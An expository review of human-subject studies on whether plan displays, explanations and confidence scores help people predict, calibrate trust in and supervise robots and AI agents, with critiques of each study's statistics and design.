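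Partial credit requires a planner that scores every option, and it can hide dangerous mistakes. A robot's planner might score passing a person on the left almost as high as passing on the right. Someone who predicts the wrong side would lose almost no credit, but could step into the robot's path. Where such a mistake could hurt someone, the designer should also report how often people's predictions were exactly right.

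### Scoring each prediction twice

The designer should record whether each prediction matched the displayed plan and whether it matched what the system then did. If the display is off during the test, the software can still log the plan the display would have shown.

Suppose a software agent has four possible actions at each step. A user predicts the step in its plan 90% of the time, but the agent follows the plan on only 40% of steps. Over 100 steps:

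- On the 40 steps where the agent follows its plan, the user is right 36 times.
- On the 60 steps where it departs from the plan, the user predicts the planned step 54 times and is wrong every time.
- On the other six of those 60, the user predicts some other action. If the user's errors and the agent's departures are both spread evenly over the three remaining actions, about two of these predictions will be right by luck.

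The user correctly predicts the planned step 90% of the time but the agent's actual step only 38% of the time. The user would also score 38% against the behaviour if the display were confusing and the agent reliable, with the user predicting the planned step 40% of the time and the agent following it 90% of the time. Out of 100 steps, the user would get 36 right by predicting the plan and about two by luck.

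| | Predictions that match the plan | Steps that follow the plan | Predictions that match the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear display, unreliable executor | 90% | 40% | 38% |
| Confusing display, reliable executor | 40% | 90% | 38% |

A designer who measured only the last column could spend months redesigning a display that people already understood. These figures assume that users are no more likely to make mistakes when the agent departs from its plan. Difficult steps may cause both, so the designer should count the cases rather than multiply the percentages.

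People who read the plan accurately can even predict less well than people who never saw it. If the unreliable agent asked the user for help on 45 of the 60 steps where it departed from the plan, someone who had never seen the plan could predict "ask for help" every time and be right on at least 45 steps.

### Measuring how predictable the system feels

People's sense of whether they can predict a system may affect how they use it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring this sense. The researchers used expert reviews, interviews and a trial to reduce 60 statements to six. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the overall score is the average.

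The scale measures three kinds of perceived predictability. Epistemic predictability is whether people think they have seen enough of the system to predict it, and aleatory predictability is whether they think it behaves consistently. A fair die has low aleatory predictability, because watching more rolls will not help anyone predict the next one. Effective predictability is people's overall feeling that they can tell what the system will do.

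| Kind | What the two statements cover |
|---|---|
| Effective | The system behaves predictably; the user can tell how it will probably respond |
| Epistemic | The user has seen enough responses to predict it; past responses show what to expect |
| Aleatory | The user can tell why it makes its decisions; its behaviour follows a consistent pattern |

In Schuff and colleagues' scoring example, a person rates the effective statements 4 and 5, the epistemic ones 3 and 3, and the aleatory ones 6 and 5, for an overall score of 4.3. This person finds the system fairly consistent but has not seen enough of it, so more practice might help. Such clear differences may be rare, because scores for the three kinds of statement correlated at about 0.88 to 0.90 in the first study, so the overall score will usually be enough.

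That study had 200 participants and used a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Average ratings were about two points higher for the most predictable version than for the most random one, so the scale responds to large differences in predictability.

The second study, also with 200 people, used a working classifier that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. People saw 20 examples, predicted the classifier's output for new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire. Their predictability ratings had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.05, p = 0.48). In a more flexible statistical model that also accounted for trust, time spent and other factors, higher ratings were associated with moderately better predictions (p = 0.01). The two results may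 differ because people who trusted the classifier more gave higher predictability ratings but made worse predictions, which could hide the link in a simple correlation.

When Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the classifier, people's predictions became less accurate, but their ratings did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that people had their own opinion of each review and mistook that opinion for an understanding of the classifier. People have no such opinions about which class a coloured shape belongs to, but most know how they would put a mug in a fridge, so they could make the same mistake about a household robot.

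### Common faults

Many tests include only successful runs, in which the robot has usually followed its plan, so the two scores for each prediction will nearly always agree. People can also do well on these tests by assuming that nothing will go wrong. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* simulated 30 failures, one for each combination of five objects and six causes, and showed each participant two failures per cause in the explanation stage. A prediction test should mix failures like these with successes, because people who saw only failures would learn to expect one every time.

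Some studies ask people how much they trust the system, or how good its explanations are, instead of asking them to predict. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly. Questionnaires can be a poor measure even of trust. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that survey answers missed changes in people's trust. The researchers detected those changes by having people supervise the robot while doing another task.

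People can also predict a robot accurately without trusting it. The robot in the first section, for example, is easy to predict because it drops every mug. To check whether trust is calibrated, the designer can ask people how many of the next 20 tasks they expect the robot to complete and compare their answers with the number it completes.

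## What experiments found about prediction

Edmonds and colleagues' experiment with the bottle-opening robot comes closest to the kind of test described above. One group had no display, and everyone made predictions with the displays switched off. Most other experiments measured something close to prediction, such as how well people could describe a robot or judge a plan while watching it play out. Readers can easily mistake those results for evidence that a display helps people predict what a system will do next.

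### Predicting the bottle-opening robot

Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned students to five groups. Everyone watched the robot try to open the same medicine bottle twice, succeeding once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display beside each video, showing the diagram of the action grammar, the picture of the forces on the gripper, or both. At the end of each video, the fifth group read a short explanation, written by the researchers, of why the robot had succeeded or failed. In one example, the researchers listed pushing and twisting the cap, three times each, as the key actions.

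Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a video, with no display, of a new, successful run on the same bottle. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the robot's next action from a list.

The analysis covered 150 people, 30 in each group. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average was above the video-only group's, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

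| Seen with the videos | Gain in prediction | Gain in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram and touch picture | 0.85 (p = 0.002) | 0.63 (p = 0.019) |
| Diagram | 0.77 (p = 0.004) | 0.59 (p = 0.027) |
| Text summary | 0.55 (p = 0.036) | Not significant |
| Touch picture | Not significant | Not significant |

Both groups with the diagram trusted the robot more than the text group did (p = 0.022 and p = 0.030), which supports the paper's main claim that live displays of the robot's decisions promote trust better than a text summary does. The prediction results don't show what Edmonds and colleagues go on to suggest, that a display must also keep pace with the robot if people are to predict its behaviour. The text group saw its summary only after the robot had finished, yet it predicted better than people who had seen only the videos, and neither diagram group did significantly better than the text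 group.

This doesn't show that the text is as good as the diagram. With 30 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The gap between the text and the combined display was about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for the live display.

The evidence on trust is also weaker than the evidence on prediction. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The diagram's two gains in prediction would still be significant, but the text's gain in prediction and all the differences in trust would not. The best-supported finding is therefore that the diagram helped people predict what the planner would do, though the paper leads with the trust results.

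Edmonds and colleagues use prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because they assume that people trust a robot more if they can predict what it will do. The text group's results are a reason to treat prediction accuracy and trust separately, because the group's accuracy rose but its trust ratings did not rise significantly.

The diagram and the text may have helped because both named the robot's actions, and the prediction questions used the same names. People who had seen only the videos had to work out which movements counted as "push" and which as "grasp", and pushing is particularly hard to spot on video. The touch picture showed the push as a patch of red but didn't name it. A sixth group, given the action names as captions but no plan, would have shown how much of the gain came from knowing the names.

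Misread colours probably don't explain the touch picture's poor result, because Edmonds and colleagues left out 13 recruits who failed a test of whether they understood the picture. The experiment provides little evidence about how well people can predict failures or what the robot will do with unfamiliar locks, since the test run was a success on a bottle that everyone had already watched the robot handle.

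### When the display gives the answer

Verma and colleagues compared two ways of describing a program that plays a simple version of Zelda. One group read about six capabilities, such as defeating the monster, and the other read about the keystrokes the program can use. In each of five questions, participants then saw two pictures of the game and had to say which sequence would lead from the first to the second.

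The results come from 43 people in the capability group and 41 in the keystroke group. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster. They also got more answers right, but the paper reports significance tests only for time.

The two groups chose from different sets of answers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The capability group compared short lists of steps, while the keystroke group compared strings of a dozen or more letters and had to trace the player's path across the board to check each one. Shorter answers would probably have saved time even if people had learned nothing about the program from the capability descriptions. Both groups also answered questions about what the player could do to reach the second picture, not what this particular program would do.

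The study gives better evidence that people understood the descriptions. Participants picked a short summary of each capability from eight options. Everyone chose correctly for four of the six capabilities, and 91% and 84% did for the other two. A fairer test of prediction would give both groups the same answer options, such as pictures of where the player might be ten seconds later.

In the *PerceptTwin* study, 93 people judged whether a robot's plan would succeed. Along with a picture of the real scene, they saw either a simulation of the robot carrying out the plan or, as the baseline, a video of the robot's map of the scene, drawn as a cloud of points. Two of the five questions were about plans in which every step worked but the final arrangement might be wrong. The other three were about plans that failed partway through, for example because the robot tried to open the fridge while holding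 something, or was too short to put a traffic cone on top of a dumpster.

Accuracy was higher with the simulation for both kinds of plan, but the gain was significant only for plans that broke down, where it was as high as 18%. In those cases the simulator could show an error message, so viewers might have got the answer by reading it. The researchers expected a strong effect for this reason.

The questions have another problem. The correct answer for all three plans that broke down was "failure", so anyone whom the simulation made more pessimistic about robots in general would have scored better on them without understanding any plan better. General pessimism would not have helped on the other two questions, which included one success and one failure, and the gain on those was not significant. Two questions are too few to tell whether pessimism explains the gain. A larger set should include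 plans that look as though they will break a precondition but don't.

A display for someone who approves plans before a robot runs them should show error messages. But after seeing an error message, that person may still be unable to predict the same problem in the next plan without the simulator.

### Describing a robot and predicting it

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested a live view of a robot's plan on people who had no training with it. The robot, a small tracked vehicle, roamed a pen looking for humans. Its plan had six drives, which are goals with priorities and triggers. For example, "Emergency Avoid" makes the robot back away when its sensors detect something close to a corner, and "Sleep" becomes more urgent the longer the robot has been awake. The display showed the drives as a branching diagram and lit up the active ones.

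Wortham and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with an online video and once with visitors watching the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol. People wrote down what they thought the robot was doing and why, for instance why its lights flashed. One researcher, who did not know who had seen the display, scored the answers for accuracy.

| Experiment | People | Average score without display (out of 6) | Average score with display | p |
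|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | 45 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 0.0065 |
| Science centre | 55 | 1.89 | 3.52 | 0.0013 |

These large differences appeared in both settings, but some of the answers were on the screen. The robot's lights flashed as part of a drive labelled "Detect Human", so a viewer could explain the lights by reading the label. At the science centre, people could also keep watching the robot while they filled in the questionnaire.

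The study didn't ask participants to predict what the robot would do next, and their written answers suggest that some would have struggled. Knowing that the robot is looking for humans isn't enough to predict when it will stop, reverse or turn. An observer also needs to know what triggers each drive. The display lit up "Sleep" whenever the robot sat still with its lights off, but only one person in the online display group said it stopped to sleep. The question about why it stopped was ambiguous because the robot also paused briefly to look around, and Wortham and colleagues left it out of the online scores. Other participants, including some with science degrees, thought the robot might be mapping the room in 3D or looking for certain colours.

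Later studies presented the same kind of information in other ways. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud. This improved people's understanding significantly, by an amount comparable with the screen display. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in a follow-up also called *Improving Robot Transparency*, used a phone to show the robot's drives next to it in the camera picture. They tested this on 45 people and concluded that it improved understanding, but they printed only a selection of the written answers and did not score them. The printed answers from both groups include "Occasionally taking pictures".

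Rotsidis and colleagues also report that 17 of 20 people with the app would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it (p = 0.038). Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same numbers. Wortham co-wrote all three papers, so a replication by another team would add more than another study by the same team.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) measured description and prediction in the same people, and the results for the two differed. The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, watched a program play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the program had to attack one of four objects on the map.

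The program estimated the future score from each possible attack by adding up six parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. One display showed these parts as bars. In an invented example, attacking a fort has a bar of +120 for damage to the enemy and one of −30 for harm to friends, for a total of 90. If another attack totalled 50, the program would choose the fort. A second display used saliency maps to show which properties of the objects, such as their health or size, most affected each bar. Participants saw the bars, the maps, both or neither.

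At the end, participants described how the program made its decisions. The group with both displays scored significantly higher than the control group, which had neither (p = 0.005), and no other group clearly beat the control group. These scores rate the descriptions, so they don't measure how well participants could predict the program's decisions.

People who had seen the bars showing predicted scores also described the program better. One of the ideas that earned credit was that the program tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen the bars. Only eight people noticed a subtler problem, and all eight had seen the bars. The program predicted heavy penalties for attacking its own side, even though, once trained, it did so only when it had no alternative. Noticing this would help a developer looking for faults, even if it rarely helped anyone guess the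 next attack.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Participants in the strategy-game study predicted each attack before they saw the program's choice and the explanation for it, so each explanation could help them predict only later decisions. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved over the 14 decisions, and no group did best throughout. This study is probably the 124-person one that Koujalgi and colleagues rescored with partial credit.

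Accuracy depended heavily on which decision people were predicting. For four decisions, at least 75% of people with no display were right, which left little room for a display to help. For three others, people with no display did best and people with both displays did worst. In one of these three, it was enough to predict that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen and predicted a different target.

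People with both displays also took longer. At every decision, the two displays together added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each added alone. They ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

At two further decisions, the program chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group predicted the choice more accurately than random guessing (25%). At the first of these decisions, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. The program was taking its own health into account, which the saliency maps could reveal, and some of the people who had seen both displays and answered correctly mentioned the program's health in their reasons.

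The bars may have helped at another decision, where the program attacked an enemy fort. Most people expected it to attack a nearby tank to protect a friend. Of the 19 people counted as predicting the decision correctly, 13 had seen the bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, found a similar mixture in Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Their saliency maps showed whole objects. To measure an object's importance, they covered it with the background colour and recalculated the program's score for its chosen move:

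importance of object = score with the object visible − score with it covered

If moving down scored 12 with some pellets visible and 7 with them covered, the pellets' importance would be +5. A ghost in the way would usually have negative importance.

Forty people watched short clips that ended just before an important turn. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw three saliency maps of the same moments. Everyone predicted which way the player would go. The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%.

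If the spreads reported with these averages are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points worse with the maps to 9 points better. The study therefore rules out a very large average benefit, but the maps could still help by a useful amount. The maps were also at a disadvantage because they replaced the screenshots, so people in the saliency group could see which objects mattered but not clearly what the objects were or where the walls ran. A designer would normally lay the map over the game, which the study did not test.

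The test favored the maps in one respect. The formula uses the move the program has already chosen, so a map shown before the prediction could hint at the answer. Few people are likely to have noticed any such hint. In a separate task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a clip they had just seen, and they were right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of that task to 65.5% in the second, so longer training might have made the maps more useful.

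The averages were similar, but the results differed greatly between clips. The maps led to better predictions on two of the ten clips (p = 0.007 and p = 0.025), and the screenshots led to better predictions on one (p = 0.027). In one clip where the maps helped, the player could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some pellets. Most people with screenshots (75%) predicted left, and nearly all their explanations mentioned the cherry. Most people with maps (60%) correctly predicted down. The program had learned only which moves led to high scores, not the rules of the game.

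### Displays for passengers

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues studied three kinds of information that an automated vehicle could show its passengers: what the car has detected, what it expects other road users to do, and the path it plans to take. They looked at how this information affects trust, situation awareness and cognitive load (the mental effort that a display demands).

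*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports the two largest studies. One used a simulation with 280 people, and the other used a recording of real traffic with 238 people, showing the predictions and planned manoeuvres of a working prototype. Showing the car's planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users made people feel safer. Colour was the best way to show how uncertain a prediction was.

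Showing predicted paths for everyone on the road may give people too much to follow, though. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which showing these paths increased cognitive load, while showing the car's own planned path increased trust. It also cites research in real vehicles that supports showing detected objects and the planned path.

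Other studies varied the form of the display. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) used virtual reality to compare four ways of showing information, which used augmented reality, a head-up display or bands of light. All four increased trust compared with no display, but they hardly differed from one another. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed moderate differences. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* found that a miniature model of the surroundings raised trust the most, while a human-like chauffeur was not significantly better than a display of the car's indicators.

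These results concern how passengers feel about the car and how much effort the display takes. They don't show whether a passenger can tell that the car is about to brake. Situation awareness is the closest measure of prediction, because its usual definition includes anticipating what will happen next, but it also covers noticing and understanding what is already there.

A prediction test would be easy to add to a recorded drive. The researcher could stop the video as a cyclist approaches a junction and ask viewers whether the car will brake, keep its speed or change lanes. The screen could show the cyclist's predicted path but not the car's planned path, because that would give away the answer.

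### Do displays work by correcting wrong beliefs?

A display may improve prediction when it corrects a specific wrong belief about the system, which would explain these mixed results. Bayes' rule, used in the first section, makes this more exact. Suppose the system can take one of two actions, and the display is nine times as likely to appear before the action it actually takes as before the other. The table shows how the display affects three observers.

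| Probability given to the right action before | After the display | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | Right | Right |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | Wrong | Right |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the observer who starts at 0.30 makes a better prediction. The one who starts at 0.90 was already right. The one who starts at 0.05 learns a good deal from the display but is too sure of the wrong answer to change it. A test that counts right and wrong predictions would record no benefit for either of the last two.

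The cherry example from Ms. Pacman fits the middle row. Most people who saw screenshots made the same mistake for the same stated reason, and the map showed that other objects mattered more. The easy decisions in the strategy game fit the top row. So do the easy questions in the study by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, where demonstrations chosen to contradict people's expectations helped only on hard questions. In Belsare and colleagues' joystick study, naming the one object the robot was aiming for worked about as well as listing every candidate. We would expect this if the users' main mistake was about the target.

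A display does not always help people who hold a wrong belief. At the two decisions where the program attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest enemy, people shared a mistaken expectation and still did no better than chance with both displays. They may have been too confident, like the observer at 0.05. More probably, the displays did not address the mistake directly. People saw bars and maps for earlier decisions and had to work out a general rule, whereas the Ms. Pacman maps showed the situation that people had to judge.

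The explanation also can't account for displays that make predictions worse, because in the table accurate information never lowers the probability of the right action. The people who did worse with both displays had more information than the control group, and apparently gave too much weight to parts of it. A fuller explanation would have to include the effort of finding the relevant fact among the others.

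The bottle-opening results fit the explanation only loosely, because people who saw only the videos may have lacked the words for what they saw rather than believed something false. The mug and the fridge are a clear example of a false belief, but the *PerceptTwin* study can't distinguish the effect of correcting that belief from the effect of showing an error message.

The Ms. Pacman evidence is also less certain because the researchers singled out that clip after seeing the results. If the screenshot group did badly on a clip by chance, the maps would look helpful there even if they had no effect. The reasons participants gave make chance a less likely explanation for the cherry result, but ruling it out would take a new experiment.

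Such an experiment could use the fridge robot. Before showing any display, the researcher would ask people whether the robot can open a door while holding a mug. Half would then read "The robot has one arm, so it needs an empty gripper to open a door." The other half would read something true but irrelevant, such as how long the battery lasts. With the text removed, everyone would predict the robot's first action in tasks that involve putting a mug in a closed fridge and tasks that involve putting it on an open shelf.

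If the explanation is right, the first message should help people who answered the opening question wrongly, but only when the fridge is closed. If it also helps people who already knew about the gripper, it may work by drawing attention to the door. If it makes people predict "open the door" even for the shelf, they have learned the phrase without understanding the precondition.

The researcher would need about 42 people with the wrong belief in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in correct predictions about the closed fridge. If 50% of recruits hold that belief, the study would need about 170 people, slightly more than the bottle-opening study had. The opening question might start people thinking about the arm, so a further group should predict without answering it.

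## Trust that rises without better prediction

Someone supervising a planner has to decide on each run whether to let it continue or step in. A display helps with that decision if it looks different when the planner is about to fail. But a tidy list of steps may look the same whether or not the planner is about to fail. People may still take the tidiness as a sign of competence and step in less often, even though they are no better at predicting what the planner will do.

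Trust ratings also rose in the bottle-opening and joystick studies, but neither study tested whether people trusted the robot more on runs where it would succeed.

### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a software agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and exchanging currency. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, then turned each main step into a single action. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed.

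One group of participants could edit the agent's plan, one could control its execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Editing let participants rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one step into two, before the agent started. Participants who controlled the execution saw each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, ask for a different one, or choose an action themselves and fill in the details. Afterwards they could tell the agent to try the step again.

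Everyone saw the plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who had no control over either stage. The trust figures for the flawed plans are derived from the paper's calibration scores.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
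| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. The flaw in the currency plan was easy to miss because readers had to remember from the tutorial that the agent took only one action per main step. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the plan put both under one main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

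He and colleagues count trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusts a correct plan or distrusts a flawed one. Someone who trusted all six plans would score 0.50, and the four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51. But participants were asked about the outcome, and their answers were scored against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan left out a step for finding the full card number, yet the agent usually succeeded anyway, so trusting it was reasonable. The travel plan was correct, but the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. The 81% who trusted that plan count as calibrated, even though most of them were wrong about what would happen.

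People fixed some errors when they could intervene. Controlling the actions raised the share of correct trips from 6% to 23%, and editing the plan raised the share of correct currency exchanges from 0% to 10%. But people also damaged good plans. When they could only edit the plan, the share of correct alarms fell from 95% to 75%.

Neither kind of involvement significantly improved trust calibration. In the currency task, every run without plan editing ended with the wrong result. Afterwards, 52% of people with no control still trusted the execution, as did 56% of those who could approve or change each action. Both are well below the 89% who had trusted the plan, so seeing the actions may have made some people more doubtful. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

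People in the study trusted wrong plans about as often as right ones. Every group saw a plan, so the study can't show that displaying one raises trust. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be just as hard to spot.

### A display of a chatbot's traits

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) included a group with no display. It studied a chatbot, not a planner, so it provides no direct evidence about predicting a sequence of actions. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, one group saw a circular chart of how strongly the instructions were expected to bring out traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

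The chart came from the network's activations. For empathy, the researchers had the model answer questions under compassionate instructions and then under detached ones. Subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first gave a direction that stands for empathy. They scored new instructions by how far the activations pointed in that direction:

score = (activations · trait direction) ÷ length of trait direction

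The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding as in a linear probe. The researchers then rescaled the scores so users could compare traits.

After ten minutes of chatting, the group with the chart rated its trust at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the other group (p = 0.042). It was not significantly more confident about predicting unintended behaviour (p = 0.53). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. Participants had also rated their trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The difference in final trust ratings was also the only significant result among ten comparisons.

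The study did not test whether the chart helped people predict the chatbot correctly. Participants estimated its traits only before they saw the chart, and they misjudged 11 of the 15 that the researchers could analyse. The researchers compared these estimates with the chart's own scores, not with what the chatbot later wrote. Participants still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

### Standing too close to a robot

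Trust can also rise too far even when prediction improves. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) studied people who learned to predict a robot by watching it, without any display of its plan. Twenty-five people watched videos of a robot arm reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table. Before and after the videos, they saw three possible motions for a given situation and picked the one they had expected. They chose the robot's real motion 62% of the time before the videos and 77% afterwards.

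The videos didn't help with bottle positions they left out. When the robot moved less naturally, relying more on its shoulder and less on its wrist, accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%, and showing up to 29 examples instead of 13 didn't raise it further.

The researchers asked another 16 people to stand as close to the real robot as they could while still feeling confident that the arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the videos, they stood 7.35 inches (about 19 cm) closer on average. Their average position was then about right, but eight of the 16 were too close. The increase in the number standing too close was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). People rated their own comfort almost the same before and after the videos (6.52 and 6.56 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

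The researchers didn't test how well these 16 people could predict the arm. They also had no group that stood beside the robot twice without watching the videos in between, so some people may have moved closer because they had stood there before. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people back. Marking the arm's reach on the floor would be better, since people could then learn to predict the motion without guessing the safe distance.

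### When higher trust is right

Greater trust can be useful even without better prediction. If a robot succeeds on 80 of 100 runs and its supervisor interrupts half of them, a display that makes the supervisor interrupt less often may be an improvement, even if it reveals nothing about any particular run. But trust ratings can also rise when a display leads people to accept mistakes. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to compare how often people rely on the system when it is right with how often they rely on it when it is wrong.

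In the invented example below, a supervisor sees 100 plans and either approves each one or steps in. Of these plans, 80 would succeed and 20 would fail.

| Display | Good plans approved (of 80) | Bad plans approved (of 20) | Gap between the two rates | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 20 points | 66 |
| A | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 20 points | 78 |
| B | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 70 points | 88 |

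Display A makes the supervisor more willing to approve good and bad plans alike. The gap between the two approval rates stays at 20 points, so the supervisor is no better at telling them apart. Correct decisions still rise from 66 to 78 because most of the plans are good. Display B raises approval of good plans by the same amount and also helps the supervisor reject bad ones.

Whether display A is useful depends on how reliable the system is. If only 40 of the 100 plans were good and the approval rates stayed the same, people would make 58 correct decisions without a display, 54 with A and 84 with B.

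Whether a display is worth using also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the original example, display A prevents 16 needless interventions but lets four more bad plans through. It is worth using only if a bad plan does less than four times as much harm as a needless intervention. That might be true for a robot putting away mugs, but probably not for an agent making bank transfers.

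Matching the overall approval rate to the system's reliability isn't enough. A supervisor who approved 80% of plans at random would match this robot's success rate but would approve 16 of the 20 bad plans. Similarly, the people beside the robot arm stood at about the right distance on average, but half of them stood too close.

Like a prediction test, this test needs plenty of failures, and people have to decide before they see the outcome. Someone who will use the system for months should also see a realistic mix of good and bad plans, because people may approve plans more readily after a long run of successes.

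### The comparison in practice

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using a model that answered difficult science and mathematics questions. They had five groups of 25 people. The participants knew the school-level material but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

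| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because showing the full reasoning produced an equally large gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and the same overall accuracy (60.4%). People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides, which matters if a missed error has serious consequences. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements,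 so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance. People called the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other explanation, and it also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a plan display. Twelve people judged answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. With a flowchart of the agent's actions, they correctly judged 92% of the right answers but only 39% of the wrong ones. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the figures were 100% and 65%. The list might show that the agent had calculated a museum membership price without allowing for guests.

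People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Each display came with different tasks, so the list may have done better partly because its tasks were easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the list and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original interface were.

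### Showing uncertainty and failures

A supervisor can use a confidence score to decide when to step in only if the score is lower on the runs that fail. An agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the supervisor choose which tasks to check.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to rate their confidence after finishing each task. The newer models' ratings were better calibrated. In customer-service tasks, their ratings also generally separated successes from failures better. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, this separation did not noticeably improve, and some of the newest models did worse.

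A rating given at the end also comes too late to prevent a bad action. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), uncertainty at an early step can carry over into later ones and accumulate. A designer would therefore want a score before each hard-to-undo action and have to test whether people use it well. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), people placed more trust in an agent that planned under uncertainty when it communicated at suitable moments than when it didn't communicate. The reported ratings don't show whether that trust was deserved.

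Visible failures have had a clearer effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that the automatic checks missed, or had one that they caught. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that the checks had not caught, while feeling highly confident. Some checked the code themselves, but in general ways that couldn't have exposed the defect.

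A record of past failures might bring a supervisor's general trust down to the right level. But it would only help the supervisor decide whether to step in if the next failure recognisably resembled earlier ones. Designers may do better to make silent failures visible. In the currency task, for example, a program could have compared the request with the planned actions and displayed "Two transactions requested, one planned". This warning would have appeared for the faulty plan and disappeared once the user split the step.

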